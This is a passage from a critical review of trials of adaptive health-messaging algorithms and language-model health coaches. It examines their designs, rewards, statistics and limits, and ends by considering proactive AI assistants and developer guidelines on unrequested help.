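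The group without messages also walked more once the study began, by 390 steps a day in the first month, which is more than the algorithm added. Without this comparison group, the algorithm would have appeared to add 676 steps, more than twice its estimated effect.

Everyone in the trial, including the group assigned no messages, kept getting the Fitbit app's standard reminders to be active. The random messages may have added so little partly because they were similar to these reminders. In the exit survey, 78% of respondents in the algorithm's group said they would recommend the messages to friends or family, but so did 49% of those who had received no study messages. The 78% is therefore weak evidence that people liked the algorithm's messages.

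### Who dropped out of the analysis

The results cover 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomized. (The paper gives 68%, which doesn't match its own numbers.) Another 1,522 withdrew, and 1,511 had too few days of step data. The trial was only for people who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, which the team later checked against Fitbit records. Most of the remaining 2,719 were presumably excluded because they had underestimated their walking when they signed up. Removing them shouldn't bias the comparison, because the messages couldn't have affected how much they walked before the study.

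Dropout after the study starts is a bigger problem. In the group without messages, 13.5% withdrew, compared with 10.6% of everyone else. Those who left the group without messages may have been keen walkers disappointed to get none, or people who had lost interest in walking, and these two possibilities would bias the result in opposite directions. The comparison with random messages is less prone to this bias because people in both groups got a message every day.

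The published version reports the same differences in steps as the preprint but describes the study's limits more openly. It says that the analysis leaves out many randomized people, that the team registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov only retrospectively, and that the reward may have been the wrong one.

### Why asking people about their barriers didn't help

Under the survey-based rule, people rated themselves from 1 to 5 on each of the six themes, and the program sent more messages on themes where they scored low. Someone who scored 2 on planning and 4 on everything else would get planning messages on three days in eight and each other theme on one day in eight. People who preferred mornings got 70% of their messages in the morning. At two months, this group walked only 12 steps a day more than the random group, with an interval of 160 steps either way.

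Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The survey-based rule sent more messages about physical opportunity than the other methods did, and these messages got the worst ratings. They often assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby, and users without them said so in their comments. Barriers also change from day to day, for instance between home and work, but the rule relied on answers people gave once at the start.

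The first explanation is convincing. The second fits less well with what the algorithm did, because the data that most influenced its choices (steps before the study, weight and age) were also fixed. The previous day's steps, the most influential feature that changed, had less influence than any of these. If the algorithm did better than the survey, tracking people's daily changes probably wasn't the main reason.

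A third possibility is that a message often can't remove a person's biggest barrier, such as a lack of pavements. At the start, participants rated ability among their smallest barriers, so the survey-based rule sent relatively few messages about it. But the algorithm, which learned only from how much people walked after each message, sent 10% more ability messages than the random group got. The size of a barrier is different from how much a message about it helps, just as a smoker's risk of lapsing is different from how much a prompt helps.

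The algorithm also sent 7% more of its messages in the afternoon. Given these shifts, part of its advantage may have come from learning what works for most people rather than from tailoring messages to each person. A fifth group that got mostly ability messages at 3 pm, with no algorithm, would show how much the tailoring added.

### DIAMANTE's 19% gain

An earlier trial, DIAMANTE, reported a much larger effect. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression took part for 24 weeks. About a quarter preferred Spanish, and many came from San Francisco's public clinics, so the trial reached people whom studies of Fitbit owners tend to miss.

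Each morning, the algorithm chose a message about the previous day's steps, a motivational message and one of four times to send them. It could also send neither message. A second group got the same kinds of message at random, and a third got only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% in the algorithm's group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the third.

| Group | Estimated daily steps at the start | Change over 24 weeks | Estimated daily steps at the end |
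|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 3,197 | +606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | +59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | +136 | 3,616 |

The result looks much less impressive in the last column, which adds the first two. The algorithm's group began about 500 steps behind the random group and finished 46 ahead. The initial gap could have been due to chance, and any temporary part of it would have closed without the algorithm. The trial recruited from January 2020 to June 2022, when pandemic restrictions could have reduced participants' walking at different times.

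The statistical model also let people differ in how much they walked but not in how quickly their walking changed. Its very small p-values therefore probably overstate the certainty, because the model treats thousands of daily step counts as separate evidence about the trend when each group has only about 55 people. Among the 105 participants recruited online, the trend in the algorithm group was not significantly better than in the other groups. The difference came mainly from the 63 clinic patients.

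People in the algorithm's group also got roughly 18% more messages. The random method sent no step feedback on about 20% of occasions and no motivational message on 24%, compared with 6% and 9% for the algorithm. The trial therefore can't show whether any difference in steps came from better-chosen messages or from more of them. Phones counted the steps, and participants had no instructions about carrying their phones. A text reporting yesterday's total might raise the count without more walking, by getting someone to take the phone on a walk that previously went uncounted.

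Aguilera and colleagues planned for 276 participants but enrolled far fewer because of the pandemic. Their result is a reason to run a larger trial in the same clinics, but I wouldn't rely on the 19% figure.

### NudgeRank's 84,764 users

Singapore has used a learning system, NudgeRank, on a far larger scale. It sends exercise messages through a mobile health app with more than 1.1 million active users. In *NudgeRank*, Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (2024) compared 84,764 users who received its messages for 12 weeks with 84,903 who received none. Users who received messages averaged 3,088 steps a day, 6% more than the 2,909 averaged by those who didn't. They also did more moderate or vigorous exercise, at 50.6 minutes a week compared with 47.0 for the other group.

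The difference of about 180 steps is close to PEARL's, but it comes from a less reliable comparison. The researchers, who work for the company that built NudgeRank, picked the first group at random and then matched the second to it on age, sex and earlier activity. Matching can't balance the groups on things the researchers didn't measure, such as an illness or a new job. They also tested only for improvement, although the difference in steps is large enough to be statistically significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

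The number of messages is another reason for doubt. The paper describes them as daily, but 1.12 million messages among 84,764 people is about 13 each in 12 weeks. People opened 13% of them, or fewer than two per person. The effect could still be real, since a notification can work without being opened, but about 13 short messages would have to raise a person's walking by an average of 180 steps a day over 84 days.

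People who opened three or more messages walked 4,445 steps a day, and those who opened none walked 2,491. Chiam and colleagues take this as a sign that engagement and activity go together. They surely do, but active people also have more reason to look at a fitness app. Those who opened nothing walked less than the group that got no messages, which suggests that grouping people by messages opened mostly sorted them by how active they already were.

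We can't learn much about personalization from NudgeRank either, because no group got the same messages without personalization. Its model represents users, their habits and the messages as points in a network, and predicts which messages each person will open or rate. It replaces about 30% of its picks with random ones to keep learning. An easy first test would be to compare how much people walked after the random messages and after the chosen ones.

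### Did the algorithm personalize, or chase noise?

A program can be called adaptive even if its algorithm ends up doing little, as with StayWell, a 60-day program of mental health texts from the same research group as DIAMANTE. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,121 adults. The algorithm chose one of six kinds of tip, or no tip, to try to raise each person's daily mood rating. Symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter across the trial, with no significant difference between people who received tips chosen by the algorithm, random tips or only mood questions.

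This may be because the algorithm's choices looked much like random ones. The average person in its group got each kind of tip about eight times, almost exactly as in the random group. If the algorithm had found that one person did best with breathing exercises and another with advice about relationships, some people should have received far more of one kind, but nobody in either group got any kind more than 18 times. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what successful personalization would achieve.

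The opposite mistake is to conclude that an algorithm has learned something when its apparent learning is due to chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this, developed using the learning version of HeartSteps. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents the design of that version's algorithm, which decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion.

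Unlike PEARL, it learns separately for each person. It starts from the results of the first HeartSteps trial and updates its estimates every night. It then uses Thompson sampling, a method that makes the chance of an action equal to the probability that the action is best. For HeartSteps, this means

P(send) = P(benefit now > estimated later cost)

where the benefit is the increase in steps over the next half hour, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the algorithm estimates the benefit at 0.10, give or take a standard deviation of 0.10, and the cost at 0.05. The chance that the benefit exceeds the cost is then 69%, so the app sends a suggestion with that probability. With more data, the standard deviation might shrink to 0.02 and the chance rise to 99%. The team keeps the probability between 20% and 80%, so that the app never stops trying both options and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

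For some users, the algorithm's estimates favoured sending a suggestion almost every time. The algorithm may have learned that suggestions helped these users, but a few chance walks early on could also have started the pattern, because each estimate affects which data come in next. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked how often the pattern would arise if suggestions had no effect.

The researchers first counted the users for whom the estimates favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time, and found 18 among the 63 people with enough data. For each of the 63, they then built a simulated copy with the same circumstances and the same unexplained ups and downs in step count, but set the effect of a suggestion to zero. They ran the real algorithm on these copies 500 times and counted again.

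About 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so the total could easily be due to chance. The direction of the pattern is harder to attribute to chance. In the real trial, the algorithm favoured sending for 17 of the 18, more than in any of the 500 simulations. For simulated users, it more often favoured not sending, probably because a suggestion that does nothing still has a downside. For 13 of the 18 people, the pattern was also very unlikely to appear in their own simulated copies.

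The test can also show whether the algorithm learned to treat situations differently. For seven of the 12 people with enough location data, it appeared to distinguish home and work from other places, a higher count than in any simulation. Suggestions seemed to work better at home or at work, which modestly supports a barely significant finding from the first trial. How much people used the app made no difference beyond chance, though the team had expected it to matter.

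These results show that the algorithm learned some real patterns, but not that it made people walk more. Learning to send suggestions to 17 people nearly all the time is also limited personalization, since a program without any learning could have served them just as well by sending everyone frequent suggestions. Measuring the value of learning requires a comparison group that gets suggestions at a fixed rate, much like PEARL's random group.

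### What a next-day reward leaves out

An algorithm can only improve what its reward measures. The five systems that target physical activity use quite different rewards. One of the five, ADAPT, is still at the design stage.

| System | What it chooses | Reward | Can it learn to stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Theme and time of one daily message | Steps in the next 24 hours | No |
| DIAMANTE | Two kinds of message and their time | Steps in the coming day | Yes |
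| NudgeRank | Which message to send | Whether the user opens or rates it | No |
| HeartSteps, learning version | Whether to send, five times a day | Steps in the next 30 minutes, less a cost for recent prompts | Yes |
| ADAPT | Whether to send, twice a day | Weekly rating of how exercise feels | Yes |

NudgeRank's reward, message opens, is the furthest from its purpose. Chiam and colleagues reason that a message has to be opened before it can change anything, and opens are quick and easy to count. But a system trained on opens will favour a message that many people open and then ignore over one that fewer people open but act on.

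PEARL measured the right behaviour, but all 12 of its actions sent a message. If users were growing tired of daily messages, the algorithm could not skip a day or learn whether skipping would help. Fatigue might not even have affected its choices, because a bandit compares actions with each other, and their ranking stays the same if fatigue lowers steps equally after every kind of message.

Adding silence as a thirteenth action would help, but it wouldn't be enough. In an invented example, each message adds 100 steps on the day it arrives but makes the user a little more tired of the app, so she walks 15 fewer steps on each of the next ten days. After ten days of daily messages, today's message adds 100 steps and the earlier ones subtract 150, so she walks 50 fewer steps a day than if the app had never contacted her. On a day without a message, she walks 150 fewer, because the earlier messages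 still affect her. The algorithm's reward is therefore 100 steps higher when it sends a message, so it keeps sending them.

Liao and colleagues warned in 2019 that an algorithm that maximizes immediate rewards may send too many prompts. DIAMANTE's algorithm had the option of sending no prompt and used it much less than random selection would have, although this may have been the right choice for its users. After PEARL, Lee and colleagues reached a similar view to Liao's and suggested that a better reward would balance the immediate response against keeping up the habit.

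HeartSteps deals with this by keeping a running total of recent prompts, which the team calls the dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a prompt since the last decision point

The higher the dosage, the more later harm a suggestion's benefit has to outweigh. In the first HeartSteps trial, after a run of recent suggestions, new ones worked less well and people walked less. With five decision points a day, the dosage halves in under three days without prompts. It can represent a person who has had too many suggestions in the past few days, but it levels off within a few weeks of steady use, so it is poorly suited to representing a slow loss of interest over months. The starting estimates may also fit poorly, because they came from healthy inactive adults, while the second trial enrolled people with raised blood pressure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*,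 a 2026 survey, notes this difference but treats it as a compromise worth making, because an algorithm that started without estimates would learn too slowly.

### Learning from one score a week

ADAPT is designed to reward lasting change directly. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-month trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, planned to begin in autumn 2026. About 75 patients will get suggestions from the algorithm. Its reward is a weekly survey score for how people feel about being physically active, because people who enjoy exercise tend to keep doing it.

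The algorithm models two ways a suggestion can affect that score. A good suggestion may lead to a walk, or make the person look forward to one, and so improve how exercise feels by the end of the week. An unwelcome one may make the app seem less useful. The algorithm treats opening the app less, leaving the watch off or skipping surveys as signs of this burden, which the model assumes lowers the score a week or more later. The chance of sending a suggestion always stays between 10% and 90%.

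The designers also had to decide how much weight the algorithm should give to future scores. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a score ten weeks away counts for 35% as much as one now. With a factor of 0.5, it counts for 0.1% as much, so the algorithm in effect plans only a week or two ahead. The algorithm did better in simulations with the 0.9 factor.

But a weekly reward gives the algorithm little to learn from. Over 36 weeks, it makes up to 432 decisions for each person and receives at most 36 scores, some of which will be missing. When a week goes well, the algorithm can't easily identify which of its 12 decisions helped. PEARL's algorithm received daily rewards from thousands of people, but those rewards couldn't reflect fatigue that built up slowly. ADAPT's weekly reward can reflect it, but its algorithm has less data because it learns mainly from one person at a time.

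Liu and colleagues tested how serious this is by simulating the trial 200 times, using models of 28 people from an earlier study. Neither the standard learning algorithm nor a version with an added reward for keeping the app useful did better than sending suggestions on a coin flip. The only version that did better also used the steps and moods recorded during the week to divide each weekly score among the 12 decisions. Its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had a large effect. These simulations share many of the algorithm's assumptions about how people respond, so real patients may well be harder to learn from.

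The team plans to use that version. The trial will compare people who get the ADAPT program with people who don't, but the program includes more than the suggestions. If the program works, finding out whether the learning contributed would require another group that gets the same program, but with a coin flip deciding whether each suggestion is sent.

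## Language models as health coaches

The algorithms in PEARL and HeartSteps could choose only among messages that people had written beforehand, and they relied mainly on step counts, locations and survey scores for information about users. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could remove both limits because it can use a person's own account of how they are doing, write a new message each time and hold a conversation. There is fairly good evidence that people like what language models write, but only weak evidence that it changes their health behaviour more than simpler software does. No published trial with people appears to have tested whether a language model can pick the right moment to send a message.

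### Reading how someone feels

Someone with a sprained ankle should be able to tell a health app about it so that the app stops suggesting walks. Karine and Marlin built a program that uses such information. A bandit algorithm, which uses Thompson sampling as HeartSteps does, first proposes either sending a message or sending nothing. If it proposes a message, a language model checks whether the message suits the person's latest description of her state, and the program sends nothing if it doesn't. The bandit then learns from the person's subsequent step count. The language model can only cancel messages, which come from a fixed set that researchers control.

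The test had no human participants. ChatGPT wrote 500 descriptions in the voice of someone able to walk, such as "I feel energized", and 500 in the voice of someone unable to walk, such as "I twisted my ankle". Three language models then judged from each description whether to send a message, and were right 88%, 92% and 99.9% of the time. The test was easy because most of the descriptions make a single clear statement, while a real user might be less clear, writing for example that her knee is a bit better and she may try later.

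The descriptions of people who can't walk also include "I do not want to walk" and "I don't have time". In the simulation, the program should send no prompt in these cases either, because everyone in this state walks zero steps whatever it does. But a real person who doesn't feel like walking may be the person the prompt is meant for. A language model that accepted every excuse would stop prompting people when they most needed it.

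Karine and Marlin simulated 50 days with one decision a day. Adding the language model clearly helped when the simulated people were unable to walk on 25% to 38% of days, but made little difference when the figure was 5% to 9%. These percentages are long-run averages based on the simulator's probabilities. Most users who occasionally catch flu or hurt an ankle are probably closer to the second group.

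Some of the benefit also came from sending fewer messages. In the simulator, each message makes later ones less effective, and 20 in a row are enough to eliminate the effect. The bandit optimizes only for the immediate reward, so it sends too many messages, and almost any method of cancelling some of them would help. Karine and Marlin suggest this may explain why the most accurate language model did not produce the best results overall, since the less accurate ones wrongly cancelled more messages. Cancelling the same share of messages at random would show how much the language model's reading contributed.

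The simulated people also always report the problem on the day they become unable to walk. Karine and Marlin acknowledge that real people may not write anything when they are ill or upset, and name a study with people as the next step.

*Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on what real people said. Sixteen people in a laboratory described their daily routines aloud to a system built on GPT-4o, which asked follow-up questions and extracted events, places and free time into a structured record. The participants then checked a summary of the record. People don't describe a day in order, and the system often broke what they said into disconnected pieces, though participants were willing to correct it. Even if the schedule is correct, a free half hour after work doesn't mean that someone has the energy or the wish to exercise. The system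 sent no prompts, so the study can't show whether prompts timed this way would work better.

### Writing a new message each day

Effects in the walking trials may have faded because the messages lost their novelty. A language model that keeps writing new messages might slow that loss, and it could also fit each message to what the person has just said. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tested whether people prefer such messages. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively. Each day for 28 days, they answered a five-minute survey, wrote a few lines about their day and received one message about exercise. The message was about their progress, the benefits of activity, the downsides of inactivity, or how they compared with other people.

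Every day, the program randomly assigned each participant to one of five ways of producing the message. Participants rated how acceptable they found each message, from 1 to 5.

| Who chose the type of message | Who wrote it | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | People, as a template | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit | People, as a template | 191 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 188 | 3.79 |
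| GPT-4 Turbo, given the last ten days' history | GPT-4 Turbo | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit | GPT-4 Turbo | 183 | 3.79 |

Messages written by the language model scored about a point higher, which is a large difference on a five-point scale. Who chose the type of message made no clear difference. One reason may be how the bandit worked. According to the formula in the paper, it predicts

rating = effect of the person's state today + effect of the message type

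The first term, which covers things like confidence about exercising, is the same for all four types on a given day, so it cancels out when the bandit compares them. The bandit could learn which type people liked best on average, but not that one type suits confident days and another suits discouraged ones. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether combining a personalizing bandit with a language model would help.

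The language model may also have been rated higher for reasons unrelated to its advice. Its messages were longer than the templates, and Song and colleagues say the length alone could have suggested personalization. The model also used what people had just written about their day, and a reply that mentions someone's exam will seem more relevant than one that doesn't, even if both give the same advice. A fairer comparison would use templates of equal length that also acknowledged what the person had written.

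Ratings fell by about a quarter of a point over the four weeks. The published analysis estimates a single trend for all five methods, so it can't show whether new wording slowed the decline. The study also didn't measure steps. Only 28 people completed the motivation survey both before and after, and their answers showed no reliable change.

Another way to personalize a message is to match its style to the reader's personality. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to recall five situations from the past week. For each situation, eight versions of a GPT-4o system decided whether a message would have been appropriate and, if so, wrote one. Four of the versions were given the person's scores on the Big Five personality traits, a standard set that includes openness and conscientiousness. People did not rate messages from these four versions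 higher than messages from the other four.

However, people who saw a larger share of personality-based messages gave higher ratings overall. Hofer and colleagues suggest that such messages may build rapport gradually. That is hard to believe because the shares ranged only from 40% to 57%, a difference of about four messages out of the average 26 that people saw. If a single personality-based message has no detectable effect, four more are unlikely to change someone's opinion of the whole system. The researchers also did not randomize the shares, which depended on the messages the system selected. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that stable differences between people could explain the pattern.

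The best evidence that model-written messages can change behaviour comes from outside health. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, randomly assigned 233 students in Beijing to weekly reports on their electricity and hot-water use, presented as text, as an image, or as an image with personalized suggestions from a language model. Over five weeks, the group with suggestions used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room each day than the text group (p = 0.014). The reduction in hot-water use was less certain (p = 0.087).

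Meters recorded the students' electricity use, so the result doesn't depend on whether they liked the messages. But the other two groups got no advice, so any practical advice might have had the same effect as the personalized advice. The analysis also left out 64 of the 233 students, mostly because of missing or invalid readings. A health trial could improve on this design by giving the comparison group equally practical suggestions written by a person.

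### Conversations that raise motivation

Most conversational health coaches borrow from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do. Meyer and Elsweiler (2025), in *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*, ran a randomized trial of its efficacy and safety in a GPT-4 chatbot. Short conversations increased people's readiness to change, and following motivational interviewing principles reduced potential harms in the chatbot's replies. The outcome also depended on whether users were cooperative, reflective or already well informed. Meyer and Elsweiler (2024), in *You tell me*, had earlier warned that research on such systems neglects how users shape what the model writes.

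*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes a similar chatbot for smokers. Its developers recruited smokers online, paid them to talk with it, and measured their readiness to quit before the conversation and again a week later. Answering questions about quitting might itself make some people readier to quit, so a before-and-after change would be weak evidence that the chatbot works.

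People who feel more ready to quit may also still not do it. Li and colleagues, who ran the electricity trial, cite an earlier study in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions. The gains had disappeared 45 days later, and no group reported acting on their intentions more. A smoker who says on Tuesday that she is ready to quit may still smoke at the bar on Friday evening. A conversation on Tuesday could help by preparing her for that evening, but researchers would have to follow her through Friday to find out whether it did.

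People seem willing to act on advice from a language model. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. But according to the paper's full title, this "does not improve their well-being". Compliance, like opening an app, is therefore a poor measure of how good a coach is.

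### What happened to diet and exercise

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared an exercise app that included a language-model coach with the same app without the coach. The coach discussed people's motives and obstacles, agreed on a weekly plan with them and reviewed it at the end of the week. The app also used the conversations to personalize its notifications. Before the study, four experts tried to provoke unsafe responses from the coach, and the team wrote 600 test examples to check the safety filters.

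For four weeks, 54 people used one version of the app or the other. Those with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app. They reported enjoying exercise more, believed more strongly in its benefits and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. However, their wearables recorded no significant difference in activity between the groups. The number of people reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled across both groups, an increase that would probably have been attributed to the coach if there had been no comparison group.

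Jörke and colleagues suggest that the change in attitudes could help people stay active later. ADAPT's designers rely on the same idea, but only a longer trial can test it. In HabitWalk, a stronger walking habit didn't make people more likely to take the next walk, although it had also seemed likely to lead to more walking.

A diet trial also found no clear benefit. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a chatbot that reported on people's food diaries. The first used fixed templates, the second had a language model reword them, and the third also offered counselling from a model trained on about 100,000 supportive replies that experts had checked. Before the trial, independent raters preferred the reworded text about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time.

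The 81 people who completed the seven-week trial did not benefit consistently. Those with counselling moved 3.3 percentage points closer to their calorie goals, compared with 0.6 for those with templates, but the difference in weekly trends was not significant (p = 0.38). Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was significant, about as many as chance would produce. Mood didn't differ significantly between groups. In every group, people sent fewer than half as many messages to the chatbot in the last week as in the first.

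Some users found the counselling generic or even counterproductive. One objected to being told that snacking "can be a way to fuel your body", which could sound like encouragement. The counselling model also had no access to the food diary, which would have shown whether a user who complained about snacking had eaten an apple or three bars of chocolate. Li and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3 8B, partly to get replies within seconds. Current models are much more capable and could easily use the diary, so a new trial might well have a different result.

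Neither trial rules out a useful effect. With about 27 people in each of two groups, a trial can reliably detect only differences of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or larger. Few health apps have shown an effect that large in a randomized comparison.

Some smaller studies are more encouraging. Song and colleagues mention a sleep chatbot that combined a bandit algorithm with a language model and improved health outcomes, but Jörke and colleagues count it among field trials with fewer than 20 participants. *Supplementary Information C*, from a review of AI exercise programs, summarizes a one-week trial of Exerbot, a partly generative chatbot. One group used a version with humour, empathy and small talk, and the other used a version without them, with about 18 people in each group. The friendlier version added an estimated 301 steps a day, with an interval from −2 to 604.

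The largest positive result may not involve a language model. *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports a Hong Kong trial that randomized 627 adults with or at risk of high blood pressure or diabetes. After 12 weeks, people given the chatbot did 576 more MET-minutes of activity a week (minutes weighted by how strenuous the activity is) than people who got only usual care. At a standard conversion, that is about 25 minutes of walking a day. The benefits lasted to nine months.

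The paper's abstract calls the chatbot "automated" and doesn't mention a language model. Participants knew which group they were in, the comparison group had no app, and the main analysis covered only 460 of the 627 participants. Even so, the result is a good reason to test conversation in larger trials. Those trials should also include a scripted chatbot, because conversation may help even when none of it is newly generated.

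### My Heart Counts

A Stanford trial now under way should provide better evidence on whether model-written messages make people walk more. *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study* (Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues) describes a two-week crossover trial in which each person gets two kinds of daily message, for a week each, in random order. In one week, a language model writes the messages to suit the person's "stage of change". For example, someone who has never considered exercising gets help with mixed feelings about it, and someone already active gets help keeping it up. In the other week, the messages are generic reminders to reach 7,000 steps. The main outcome is average daily steps in each week.

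The coach can't hold a conversation or read free text. According to *Your Heart in Your Pocket* (Handler, 2026), the model uses a few fixed inputs, such as the person's stage of change, age, physical limitations and language. People in an earlier study preferred its messages to those of human experts. The new trial is worth running because it measures steps as well as preferences.

Recruitment began in March 2026, and no results appear to be out yet. The team needs 1,000 people and says that this gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 500 steps a day. Its own assumptions imply that the trial can do better. With a standard deviation of 3,000 steps and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two weeks, the differences within people have a standard deviation of

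3,000 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 2,320 steps.

If 800 people finish, the standard error is about 82 steps, and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 270 steps. That is close to the 218-step advantage PEARL's algorithm had over random messages in its first month, so even a null result would be informative.

A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the model's messages vary while the generic reminder has the same goal every day. People might respond to the variety rather than to the match with their stage of change. A third week of messages written for a randomly chosen stage would separate the two effects. One week is also too short to detect fading, which took about a month in HeartSteps and VALENTINE. If a good message from the model gets someone walking in week one and they keep walking in week two, the generic reminder will look better than it is. The planned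 analysis includes a term for this carryover, but two short periods provide little data to estimate it.

The crossover removes differences between the two groups, because everyone gets both kinds of message. Handler presents it as an answer to the criticism that health apps attract people who are already motivated. But the participants are volunteers who downloaded a research app about their hearts, and Schmiedmayer and colleagues list this as a major limitation.

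### Has anyone tested when a language model should speak?

Most of these studies fixed the timing in advance or left it to the user.

| Study | What the language model did | What set the timing | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karine and Marlin | Cancelled unsuitable messages | Bandit, subject to the model's veto | Simulated steps only |
| Song and colleagues | Wrote a daily message | User's preferred time | None |
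| Hofer and colleagues | Decided whether to send, and wrote the message | Model, for situations already past | None |
| Li and colleagues (electricity) | Wrote weekly suggestions | Fixed schedule | Electricity and hot water |
| Li and colleagues (diet) | Reworded messages and gave counselling | User, plus an offer of counselling every Friday | Logged diet |
| Schmiedmayer and colleagues | Writes a daily message | User's preferred time | Steps |

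Bloom isn't in the table because its comparison version removed the coach and everything else the language model did, including helping with plans and notifications. Even if Bloom's users had exercised more, the trial couldn't have shown that timing was the reason.

Hofer and colleagues came closest to testing whether a language model can judge when to intervene. Their system made 3,600 decisions about whether to send a message and sent nothing in 1,255 of them, or 35%. But participants rated only the 2,345 messages it sent. They might have found the withheld ones just as appropriate, in which case the system was no better than chance at picking moments. Asking participants to rate a random sample of the withheld messages would have been a simple first check. Song and colleagues describe an earlier study by Haag and colleagues in which GPT-4 also decided when to intervene, but with fictional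 cardiac patients.

A micro-randomized trial could test this directly. At each decision point, the language model would record whether it would send a message or stay silent, and a coin flip would then decide what the program actually did. Researchers could calculate

value of the model's timing = effect of a message when the model favours sending − effect when it favours silence

If messages work about equally well whether the model recommends sending or silence, the model can't tell good moments from bad ones, however sensible its reasons sound. If messages help when the model recommends sending and do nothing or backfire when it recommends silence, the program should follow the model's advice. Testing this takes more data than testing only whether messages work. If the model recommended silence 35% of the time, detecting a difference between the two effects would take about 4.4 times as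 many randomizations as detecting an average effect of the same size. For an app that already randomizes several prompts a day, recording the model's recommendation would add little work.

Schmiedmayer and colleagues hope a language model will learn when and where to send each prompt, but they leave this to future work. The model would face the same difficulties as earlier algorithms, because writing better prompts wouldn't help it detect a craving that the user hasn't mentioned.

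## What carries over to general-purpose assistants

Companies now sell assistants that act without being asked, apparently before anyone has tested whether a language model can tell a good moment to step in from a bad one. OpenAI launched one such assistant, Dots, in September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December, OpenAI extended it from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots also works with Slack and Microsoft Teams, and OpenAI plans to let people text it, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026).

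More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival product, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But setting up an account is a weak sign of lasting use, since most Drink Less users had abandoned that app within a month.

Much of what these agents do follows from a request. A user shares a goal with Muse, which helps make a plan and then "advances the work on its own", according to Meta, as quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). But Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes an agent that "suggests ideas", and an unrequested idea is much closer to a JITAI prompt. ABC News gives a yearlong exercise plan as an example of a goal. Someone who asked for one could end up with a program much like HeartSteps, but without any guarantee that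 anyone would check whether its suggestions worked.

### What developers say about unrequested help

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

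The revised document deals directly with impulses. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

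Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave. In one example, a user asks Claude to fix one bug in a program. Claude should mention any other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If the user adds that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and encourage reliance on itself only where they would endorse that on reflection.

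Both companies therefore ask a model to predict what a person would think after reflection. The coaching trials mostly avoided this problem because participants had said at the start what they wanted to change.

ChatGPT already has one simple prompt of this kind. Since August 2025, it has asked people in long sessions whether it is "a good time for a break". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a message with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". In JITAI terms, session length is the data and the reminder is the action. The announcement reports no test of whether people who see the reminder take more breaks. OpenAI also acts on signs of distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how the company expanded access to crisis hotlines and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

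### Six conditions that made the trials informative

| Condition | Health-coaching trials | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Declared goal | Usually one, such as quitting smoking | Many separate tasks, sometimes a long-term goal |
| Consent to prompts | Participants agreed to them in advance | Users connect accounts to get tasks done |
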